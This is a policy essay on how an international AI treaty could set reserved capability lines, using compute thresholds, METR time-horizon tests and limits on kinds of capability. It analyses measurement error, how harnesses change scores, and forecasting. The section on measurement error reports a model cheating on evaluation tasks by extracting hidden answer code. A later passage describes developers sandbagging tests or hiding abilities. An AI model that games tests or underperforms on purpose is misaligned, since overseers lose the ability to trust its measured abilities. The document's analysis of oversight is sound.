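While developers were making the measured gains in efficiency, they were also increasing training compute for the largest models, by about five times a year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A reserved line would stop that increase for everyone below it. If progress in algorithms depends on growing compute, g would fall once the line took effect, and states could lower the line more slowly than past data suggest.

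In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements one at a time from small models of up to 29 million parameters and measured how much more compute each weakened model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most improvements reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate savings gives a factor of 21.7, but a model with all the improvements needed only 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM baseline, so the gains partly overlap.

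They then trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a low standard of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their estimate of a typical training budget in 2023, gives a total saving of about 3,360 times since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that saving comes from the switch to the transformer and a 2022 correction in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. The savings from both changes grow with the size of the run.

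On this account, part of the recorded yearly progress comes from an old idea that yields larger gains as training budgets grow. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if developers had adopted the transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their training runs, the standard method would still have recorded improving algorithms every year. Under a fixed line, those recorded gains would largely stop because outside developers could no longer move to larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues draw the same implication and list regulatory limits among the factors that could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

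The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. Epoch AI objected that the experiments were tiny, with LSTM runs below 10^17 FLOP, so the main result depends on extrapolating a curve across about five orders of magnitude. The study also did not test reinforcement learning or better data, the two kinds of improvement that developers have recently spent most on. Epoch AI notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than larger runs do.

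Limited compute could also slow progress by making new methods harder to discover. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reviewed the history of language models and tested several improvements on a model of about 165 million parameters. The improvements that help at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. Those that help only at large scale have cut it by a factor of 10 to 50 or more. For example, multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs, seemed of little use when researchers tried it on small models in 2019 but became important once models grew. A developer confined to small runs might discard such an idea.

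Tom Davidson, who has written on how quickly AI could advance, disputes this. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is still a lot of computation by the standards of a few years ago.

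For a reserved line, the significance of their disagreement depends on where the line is set. A run of 10^27 FLOP requires far more than the dozens or hundreds of chips these experiments use, so a line at that level would leave almost all of them legal and do little to slow discovery. A line of 10^24 FLOP with monitoring above 16 chips, as in the MIRI draft, would put them all in a supervised facility. But the exclusive project could keep testing ideas at the largest scale, and outside developers would benefit from whatever it published or leaked. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that a high line would reduce g by much.

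### Lowering the line on a schedule

The first remedy for erosion is to write a falling compute line into the treaty. States would agree on g, and perhaps on a pace s, and a formula would lower the line each year without negotiation unless a state wanted to depart from it. Developers could plan around a published schedule more easily than around a line that a committee may move at any time.

The main difficulty is choosing g. If states cut the line threefold a year and the true gain is tenfold, after three years outside developers would have 37 times the effective compute that states meant to allow. If states cut it tenfold a year and the true gain is threefold, outside developers would have 1/37 of the intended amount, and the treaty would have forbidden a great deal of harmless work. Epoch AI's interval of 2 to 50 contains both figures. Across that whole interval, the correct line after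 three years could be anywhere between about 10^26 and 10^22 FLOP.

A schedule can also go wrong when some developers gain more from better algorithms than others. If savings are larger for larger runs, as Gundlach and colleagues believe, a single g measured near the frontier would overstate small developers' gains. The cuts would then fall hardest on universities and small companies, whose models had improved least.

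Even a correct schedule gets harder to enforce over time. Scher and colleagues point out that, at a g of 3, the size of the clusters that inspectors need to monitor also shrinks threefold a year. If the threshold starts at 16 H100s, inspectors would have to watch clusters of about five after one year, single chips by the third, and consumer computers after that. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

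States could reduce the first of these problems by using the schedule as a default and correcting it once a year with new measurements. Runs in the monitored band would supply better data than researchers have now. Each correction would still come after the improvement it accounts for, and states would have to agree in advance on who may lower the line.

### Restricting research on algorithms

The second remedy is to slow g itself. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or that would undermine inspection, but would not restrict narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Their three reasons are steady progress, sudden jumps, and the possibility that some approach other than deep learning, the method behind all current leading models, could succeed with far fewer chips. A compute line would then offer little protection.

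Under the proposal, states would enforce the ban mainly by watching people, using interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. By its estimate, only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to contribute to the banned research. Inspectors would also check methods when approving runs in the monitored band, and would treat any method not on the approved list as evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

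Scher and colleagues are not excited about restricting research and concede that it is normally a bad idea. They defend it because AI capability grows through both compute and algorithms, so limiting only one lets AI advance through the other. They acknowledge the objection that tracking researchers could serve an authoritarian government, but argue that superintelligence in the hands of a few company leaders would concentrate power far more, and that narrow legal authority, shared control between states and transparency would limit abuse. They also note that governments already restrict nuclear and chemical weapons research. The comparison is imperfect because a nuclear weapon needs rare materials that inspectors can look for, while anyone with a few chips can test a training method.

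That difference makes small experiments very hard to police. The runs that Gundlach and colleagues used were at least ten thousand times smaller than the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold, and 16 unmonitored H100s could complete thousands of them in a week. How much this matters depends on the dispute about scale. If the largest gains appear only in large runs, a low compute line would already block most of them, and a research ban would add little. If researchers can find large gains in small runs, a ban would matter much more but would also be much easier to evade.

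A ban on new algorithms would leave a large part of g untouched if Epoch AI is right that data accounts for much of the measured progress. Supplying training data is already a substantial business, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. To stop progress from better data, a treaty would have to regulate how developers select, clean and write training text, which is ordinary work in thousands of firms that aren't trying to build superintelligence.

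A research ban suits the general halt that Scher and colleagues want better than it suits a regime that opens new capability in steps. In a stepped regime, the exclusive project would go on studying algorithms while outside researchers could not, and it would have to keep its findings secret for the line to hold. The approved list could still be useful there. If outside developers could use only listed methods, the project would know roughly how much efficiency each method adds. States could then raise the line by releasing a method and adding it to the list, without changing the FLOP figure, provided that outside developers had not already found the method.

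## Lines measured by capability tests

States could stop tracking algorithmic efficiency if they defined the reserved line as a level of ability. A treaty might let outside developers use any method and any number of chips, provided the finished model stays below a set score on a capability evaluation, a test of what a trained model can do under stated conditions. Better training methods would not erode this limit, because it would exclude any model above the set score, however little compute was used to train it. A good coding test would also have ranked GPT-5 above GPT-4.5, which a compute line would not have done.

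To build such a line, drafters would first name the ability they want to reserve, such as doing a week of software research without help. They cannot observe that ability in every setting, so they would choose tasks to stand in for it and keep those tasks secret so that developers could not train on them. They would also have to fix the test conditions, including the tools the model may use, how much text it may generate and how many attempts it gets. They would set the pass mark below the level that worries them, to allow for measurement error. A sequence of lines would need several pass marks, and somebody would have to write harder tasks for each one before models reached it.

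A score limit applies to models of every size, but regulators could not test them all, so they would probably use training compute to decide which ones to test.

### METR's time horizon as a scale

The best-known candidate for the scale is the time horizon, which the non-profit METR uses to compare frontier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. METR expects a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours to succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours. The model usually finishes several times faster than the expert, so the time horizon describes how hard the work is and has little to do with how long the model can run.

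METR pays skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to attempt most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives an AI agent six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success, p, to the human time, t. If h is the 50% horizon and b measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = b × ln(h / t)

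When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is one half. Two estimates for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic built in early 2026, give a rough value for b. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the model's 80% horizon at four hours, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. If the 50% horizon is 16 hours, b equals 1 and the formula reduces to p = h / (h + t).

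Suppose a treaty set lines at 50% horizons of 8, 40 and 160 hours, or roughly a working day, a working week and four working weeks. A model with a horizon of 39 hours would be allowed under the 40-hour line, yet by this formula it would complete about a fifth of the tasks that take a person 160 hours. The required reliability matters as much as the number of hours. With b equal to 1, an 80% horizon of 40 hours represents the same ability as a 50% horizon of 160 hours.

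Models have already passed the lowest of these lines. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon METR had measured by January 2026 was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. On 20 November METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing that update, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate the frontier would take about seven months to go from the 40-hour line to the 160-hour line.

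Equal multiples of task length may not be equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, and that difficulty rises steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The three lines in this example lie above the flat stretch, which is mildly reassuring about their spacing, but METR had few tasks of those lengths with which to check it.

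### Measurement error on long tasks

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June shows how far one scoring decision can move a result. METR (2026) caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. Scoring such attempts as failures, as METR normally does, gave a 50% horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes raised the estimate above 270 hours. Discarding them left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the estimate was 71 hours with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not regard any of the three estimates as robust.

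| Line | Cheating scored as failure (11.3 hours) | Cheating discarded (71 hours) | Cheating scored as success (over 270 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | Above | Above | Above |
| 40 hours | Below | Above | Above |
| 160 hours | Below | Below | Above |

A treaty could fix in advance how to score runs in which a model cheats. METR usually counts them as failures, which makes sense for a research chart because the model did not do the task. Under a reserved line, that rule would be lenient, because a model that cheats often would score lower and so stay legal, even if it could have done the work honestly. Inspectors would do better to close the loophole and rerun the task, though that takes time and they might not find every loophole.

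The shortage of long tasks is a more basic problem. In January METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks, of which only 31 take a person eight hours or longer. It had measured human times for five of those 31 and estimated the rest. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it solves, because the failures set an upper bound on the model's ability. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, and the interval around its estimate ran from about 5 to 66 hours. Since May METR has warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so they can't reliably measure two of the three lines in the example.

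Errors in the human times also make horizons uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation of METR's analysis, but that individual horizons were less stable. An error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a model measured at 40 hours might have a true horizon anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. METR's long-term trend is therefore much more reliable than its horizon for any one model, but inspectors would need the horizon for one model to enforce a line.

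Changes to the test would also cause disputes. When METR moved to the larger collection, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. The new figures mostly fell within the old intervals. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to its *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026). A revision that is small for a chart could make a forbidden model legal under a treaty.

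METR's November update adds much longer tasks, which should help measure the 40-hour line. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) also describes new tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model may therefore reach the 40-hour line on tasks that a computer can mark while doing poorly on work that needs a researcher's judgement.

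### Test scores and real work

METR acknowledges limits on what its scale covers. Its tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained, with clear criteria for success. The human times come from people who, like new employees, have little background on the project. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that the tasks are too contrived, and the human testers too few and unrepresentative, for anyone to infer much from the results about automating real jobs.

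Companies' own records suggest a large gap between performance on test tasks and on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight. By this measure, the 50% horizon for work inside OpenAI was at most about two to four hours, at a time when test tasks put the best models' horizon at about a week. Success rates also varied widely by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

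Naam compares horizons at 80% reliability and finds that estimates from test scores are 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times at Google. His comparison is rough, because he infers the test horizons from a general capability index and adjusts OpenAI's figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Epoch AI found a similar shortfall when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from its own work. None of the six, including the two that lead Epoch's capability index, met its standard for an employee.

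If the gap between test scores and real work stayed constant, states could set the line higher to allow for it. Naam argues that the gap is growing, in which case a 40-hour line would reserve a less useful model each year. The gap could also close quickly if developers learned to train models for open-ended work, and a model just under the line would then be more dangerous than its score indicated. States would need to regularly check test scores against real work, and OpenAI's monthly figures are the most detailed public data of that kind.

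### How quickly tests run out

ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation, puts models in unfamiliar interactive environments that they have to work out for themselves. People solve all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.5% when the foundation released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. A regulator who had set a line at 50% in March, expecting it to be far off, would have seen a model cross it within six months.

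The foundation published a second score for GPT-6 Astra the same day, 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) attributes the difference to the harness, the software that manages a model's tools and memory. The lower score came from a standard harness used for every company's models, and the higher from one with memory-management features that OpenAI designed. If the line were set at 80%, the same model would be legal under one harness and forbidden under the other.

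The foundation treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which is right for comparing companies. For a reserved line the higher figure matters more, because an outside developer could add the better harness after passing the test. Harnesses also keep improving after training ends, so a model that passed an honest test in the spring might exceed the mark by the autumn with the same weights. A tested line therefore still works when training methods improve, but better ways of using a model can push it past the line, so inspectors would have to repeat the test for as long as the model stayed in use.

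Writing harder tests takes months. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network with no planted route for an attacker, and it predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest for about $50. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier 2026 model, had failed every time. The institute stressed that its results show only the minimum a model can do. This is a serious limitation for a reserved line, because states would need to know the most an outside developer's model could do.

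A reserved line would also change developers' incentives. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes AI companies competing to beat one another's time horizons, and METR can currently count on them wanting to score well. With a reserved line in place, a company would instead benefit from scoring just below it. It could submit a model with a weak harness, or one it had trained to fail certain tasks and could easily restore later. Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Inspectors would therefore need access to a model's weights so they could draw out its full ability themselves, rather than rely on the developer's results.

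### Testing comes after training

The main objection to a tested line is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Since nobody can reliably predict a model's particular abilities from its planned compute, a developer acting in good faith could train a model past the line without knowing it. By the time a test reveals the breach, the weights exist, so staff can copy them, a thief can steal them, and the company can use the model to help develop the next one. Even if the developer deleted the weights, it would still know how to train the model again. Inspectors would learn of the breach too late to prevent it, which is the reason Hausenloy and colleagues gave for limiting training itself.

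A model can be in use for some time before outsiders know its abilities, as happened at Anthropic in 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October. The public learned of them on 5 November, when METR published the results of an 11-week investigation conducted at Anthropic's invitation. By then, staff who used the most capable internal model described themselves as about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, though that figure comes from informal polls and interviews.

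Inspectors could test a model during training. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as a run proceeds, and inspectors could test each one before letting the run continue. METR's evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks, so stopping for five checks would add at least five to ten weeks to a 90-day run. If training continued during the tests, each result would describe an outdated version of the model. Tests of early checkpoints would also understate the finished model's abilities, because reinforcement learning adds much of the useful ability later. To see what a checkpoint could become, inspectors would have to do some of that later training themselves, and might produce the model the treaty reserves. These checks would work best in the later stages of a run.

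### Forecasts and safety margins

Another reply is to forecast a model's ability from smaller runs or earlier models, as METR already does to some extent. In late 2025, it judged OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step from GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes that fitted the trend. That judgment relied on OpenAI having made no important change to the model's design or training incentives, so the reasoning would not carry over to a new training method. For GPT-5.6 Sol, where the test gave no usable figure, METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

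General capability scores can predict a model's time horizon quite well. In April 2026, *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) fitted a line through 14 recent models' general capability scores and their METR horizons, and predicted 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR later reported at least 16 hours, which fits the forecast but doesn't confirm it, since the true figure could be much higher. This method could save inspectors weeks of testing, but it used scores from a model that Anthropic had already trained, so it could not have helped them decide beforehand whether to allow the training run.

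Forecasts made further ahead have mostly been too low. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a median of 24 hours for the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40. By March she thought this much too conservative, and if Faisal's account is right, the best models were already near 40 hours in November. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up AI research by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. METR's estimate for Anthropic in October was about 2. The UK institute's prediction about its simulated network also underestimated progress. This is not a fair sample, because people remember the forecasts that went wrong, but underestimates are the dangerous errors for a reserved line.

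The remaining reply is that a treaty could add a safety margin by requiring the upper end of a model's 95% interval, not just the central estimate, to lie below the line. Under that rule Claude Opus 4.6, with an estimate of 12 hours, would have failed a 40-hour line because its interval reached 66. The interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, estimated at 11.3 hours under METR's usual scoring, would have ended exactly at the line. With errors of that size, outside developers would have to stop at an estimate of roughly 7 to 11 hours to respect a 40-hour line, so the 8-hour and 40-hour lines would have nearly the same effect. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the margin would set developers back six to nine months. Each better long task METR adds would narrow the interval and let states open more of the range without taking more risk.

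The margin also has to cover errors in the developer's forecast. Suppose a finished model can have a horizon 2.5 times as long as its developer forecast. With a margin of two under the 40-hour line, developers could start runs with forecasts of up to 20 hours, and a run forecast at 20 might produce a model with a 50-hour horizon. With a margin of four, the highest permitted forecast would be 10 hours, and the same error would produce a 25-hour horizon. Drafters could estimate the size of these errors by comparing forecasts with results in the monitored band, where outside developers would have to register a forecast before each run.

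### How laboratories call their own thresholds

The closest existing practice is that of AI companies, which test their models against thresholds they wrote themselves. OpenAI has two for cybersecurity, High and the more serious Critical. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) records that it treated that model as High in February as a precaution. On 7 August, according to Reuters, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, would reach Critical, and on 1 September, about seven months after the High designation, it named Astra its first model at that level. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that GPT-6.2 Astra is also Critical in cybersecurity and is the company's first publicly released model to reach High for AI self-improvement.

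OpenAI made the first of these calls on incomplete evidence and chose the more cautious classification, as a treaty's drafters would want from a developer unsure of its own model. But the consequences were far lighter than they would be under a reserved line. Crossing a threshold at OpenAI triggers stronger safeguards and restrictions on access, and the company began releasing Astra two days after calling it Critical. A company that had to hand such a model to the exclusive project or destroy it would have much more reason to conclude that the model was below the line.

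Whether a model crosses a capability line can depend on how the line is worded. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel chemical and biological weapons. Both statements can be true, because a model might help a capable group a great deal without helping it make anything new. A treaty would have to define "novel" precisely enough for inspectors from rival states to reach the same conclusion.

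Anthropic has also drawn a line for AI R&D automation, at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that in August the company said its models had not reached this line. METR then investigated and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. Taken literally, these estimates imply that AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, just short of the line. Based on the report and Anthropic's policy, Cotra thought the company had already crossed it.

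With a range that wide, neither Anthropic nor an inspector could use METR's estimate to prove which side of the line Anthropic is on, so the answer depends on which of them has the burden of proof. Outsiders cannot easily improve on the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

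## Lines that reserve a kind of capability

The dispute over whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for AI R&D automation concerns a single ability. States could base a whole treaty on specific abilities by listing those reserved for the exclusive project and leaving everything else open to outside developers, however large their models or high their overall scores. Each time states raised the line, they would take one ability off the list.

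This differs from raising the pass mark on a single scale. Suppose inspectors score a model in several fields and write s_j for its score in field j. A single scale gives each field a weight w_j, adds up the results and caps the total:

w_1 × s_1 + w_2 × s_2 + … + w_k × s_k ≤ L

When states raise L, outside developers may build models that are somewhat better at everything. A line by kind has a separate mark m_j for each reserved field and no limit in the others:

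s_j ≤ m_j for every reserved field j

When states release a field, outside developers may go as far in it as they can. States would still need tests for whatever they reserved, with pass marks above zero, because any model that writes code has a little ability at AI research.

A single scale can also miss a dangerous specialised model. Epoch AI warns that highly specialised models may score low on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, despite being very capable in their own domain. A model that was expert at designing toxins and did nothing else could be legal under a cap on the index, but a line that reserved toxin design could still cover it.

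### What the proposals reserve

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought comes closest to reserving a kind of capability. It requires a check on whether models above 10^27 FLOP trained outside the project could "meaningfully" automate AI R&D, but MacAskill does not define "meaningfully". In his summary of the treaty, members instead agree to stop training frontier models for AI R&D outside the project. A company that trained a very strong coding assistant for banks would comply with the summary, because the model was built for banking, but might violate the treaty text if the model could also automate AI R&D.

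The draft also leaves out other dangerous kinds of capability. MacAskill counts a model as safe only if it cannot help rogue actors with plans such as developing novel bioweapons, but he applies that definition to the project's own models. The project could refuse to approve a training run because of biological risks, but the draft gives it no criterion for doing so.

In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of his essay, Aguirre reserves the combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, which he argues poses the most acute risks. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth of scope and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. A developer whose system combines all three would face strict liability, meaning that it pays for harm even if it was not careless, and in some cases its leaders would face criminal charges. A system that lacks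 one of these properties would get a safe harbour, or lighter treatment under ordinary fault-based rules. His examples are a trustworthy but limited personal assistant, a self-driving car, and a capable general system that is "passive" because it largely cannot act by itself. To qualify for the safe harbour, a developer would make a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is acceptably safe in its stated use.

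That puts a price on dangerous systems, and a rich company might decide to pay it. Aguirre relies on his compute caps as the hard limit and wants licences to follow. A treaty could turn his test into a reserved line by letting only the exclusive project build the triple combination. Autonomy would then be the weak point, because an outside developer could have a passive system approved and, a week later, add a harness that lets it act unattended.

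In Plan A, a 2026 scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the United States and China jointly raise a ceiling on AI capability. According to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the scenario includes a rule that publicly released AIs "should be bad at AI research". Unlike MacAskill's condition, which applies during training, this rule applies at release, so a developer could have a stronger model in a monitored data centre.

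Another version would restrict an activity rather than an ability. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) discusses a red line that international scientists suggested in 2024, under which no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. It adds that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. The wording would allow one person to approve a thousand changes a day, which is too many to review carefully.

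### Whether abilities rise together

All these versions assume that a model can be strong in one field and weak in another. If all abilities rose together, a limit on one kind of capability, such as AI research, would limit the others too, and would in effect be the same as a limit on general capability.

Epoch AI ranked models on each of about 15 benchmarks and compared the rankings in pairs to see whether models that do well in one field also do well in others. The median rank correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field and 0.68 for two in different fields, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. If scores follow a bell curve, these figures mean that a model that beats another on a maths test also beats it on a coding test about three times in four, and on a second maths test about four times in five, so changing the field makes little difference.

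Part of that agreement comes from comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI points out that such models rank the same way on almost any test because the later one is better at everything. Comparisons among models of the same year would probably show more separation between capabilities. But the trend across years also matters over the life of a treaty. If models keep improving at everything, a fixed threshold for AI research capability will eventually bind developers who have no interest in AI research.

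Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to 39 benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sums of scores that account for most of the variation between models. One general component accounted for about half of that variation. The next was of borderline significance, and models scored high on it if they were good at long tasks with tools but worse at vision and advanced maths. A colleague recognised this pattern as "Claude", since Anthropic's models took the top places. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, in which a model writes and runs software with little help, and this had not also made its models exceptional at advanced maths.

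The post describes two worlds that would both produce such data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so a developer can only make a model better at everything at once. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate but rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. A line that reserves one kind of capability is workable only in something like the contingent world. The author considers the Claude pattern some evidence for the contingent world, but not very strong evidence.

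The general component may have weakened since developers began training models to reason at length. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the same method to four benchmarks in successive periods. The main component accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024. He suggests that the ability to search deeply for an answer is separating from the ability to recall a broad range of facts. However, the later figure is based on only four models, and with four models the main component must account for at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

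Researchers also disagree about how many kinds of capability there are. The *ADELE technical blog* lists studies that found one, two and three underlying abilities, and attributes the disagreement to changing sets of models and to benchmarks that cover too little of what models can do. Because the data don't provide an agreed list, drafters would have to choose kinds based on the dangers they pose, then find out whether developers can keep them separate.

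As a rough estimate of the overlap, suppose the correlation between AI research and mathematics is 0.7, about what Epoch AI found between fields, and the legal limit for AI research is one standard deviation above the average model. Of the models that are two standard deviations above average at maths, about 29% would then fall below the limit without their developers trying, and the rest would be illegal by accident. Developers who tried to stay below the limit might succeed much more often, but benchmark data provide almost no evidence on this, because no company has had a reason to make a general model good at maths and bad at AI research.

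### Holding an ability back

A developer could try to keep an ability out by choosing what the model trains on. The Claudiness post notes that companies invest heavily in specialised reinforcement learning environments, which are sets of practice tasks with automatic scoring. Overseers applying MacAskill's condition could remove tasks that resemble AI research. This would work to the extent that abilities depend on which tasks the model is trained on, but practice at ordinary programming would still carry over to AI research.

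"Unlearning" methods, applied after training, make a model fail questions on a chosen subject, but a short round of further training on related material often brings much of the ability back. An inspector would therefore have to fine-tune the model on the reserved subject and test it again, since a thief or a customer with the weights could do the same. Leaving the material out of the original training data seems to last longer, at least for narrow factual knowledge.

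New training methods could quickly make even a sound result out of date. In a passage of Plan A that the critique quotes, a Chinese company finds a way for models to learn on the job from small amounts of data, and regulators realise they can no longer certify a model by studying it before release. A model that was bad at AI research in the laboratory could become good at it after six months of work at a software company.

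The remaining method is to leave the ability in the model but refuse to provide it. Anthropic did this in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5. Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, quotes the company as saying it would "limit Claude's effectiveness for requests targeting frontier LLM development". Its examples were pre-training pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* points out that this is narrower than AI R&D as a whole. Anthropic treated biology and cybersecurity similarly. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, it gave a few trusted organisations Mythos 5, a version of Fable without the strict safeguards in those two fields.

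Researchers objected at once, partly because Anthropic planned to make the answers worse without telling the user. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports critics' concern that the restrictions would hamper academic research. Fortune (2026) reported that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that the policy lent credibility to the argument that safety talk serves to justify monopoly. Anthropic apologised within days and promised to make the restriction visible, but kept it in place. Willison thought Anthropic should have withdrawn it.

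Refusals of this kind depend on the developer running the model on its own servers, where it can read each request, so they would stop working if the weights were released or stolen. They would also fail MacAskill's condition, which concerns what the model can do, although they might satisfy Plan A's rule for released models. Under a treaty, states could therefore allow outside developers to hold a model with a hidden reserved ability only if inspectors also controlled where its weights went.

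### Three hard cases

The table applies the three rules to systems that a treaty would probably have to classify in its first year.

| System | MacAskill's condition | Aguirre's test | Plan A's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer that works alone for days | Probably fails above 10^27 FLOP; no check below | Strict liability if it is also able outside software | No public release unless it is bad at AI research |
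| A mathematics system that answers questions | Passes if it cannot also write and run experiments | Safe harbour as narrow and passive | Release |
| A protein model | Passes | Safe harbour as narrow | Release |

The protein model is the easiest to separate. Aguirre lists AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of narrow AI. Training on protein data does not teach a model to write software, and inspectors could confirm this quickly. But states may want to reserve some protein models because a model that designs useful proteins may also help to design harmful ones. MacAskill's compute trigger would not cover them. The xTrimoPGLM model used six times the compute of the American biological threshold, but less than a thousandth of 10^27 FLOP. A reserved field of biological design would need its own test that applies to models of every size. The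 test would also have to cover general models with some biological training, or developers would avoid it by diluting the biological data, as Hooker described.

For the mathematics system, the answer depends on how the developer built it. A program trained only to search for formal proofs has no way to run experiments. Most developers would find it cheaper to start from a general language model and train it further on mathematics, and the resulting system would keep the model's general abilities. In Epoch AI's analysis, the hardest maths benchmarks and SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, both had positive weights on the general component. Inspectors would have to fine-tune the finished system, then test it for programming and AI research as well as mathematics. The law could allow outside developers to offer such a system if its weights stay in monitored facilities.

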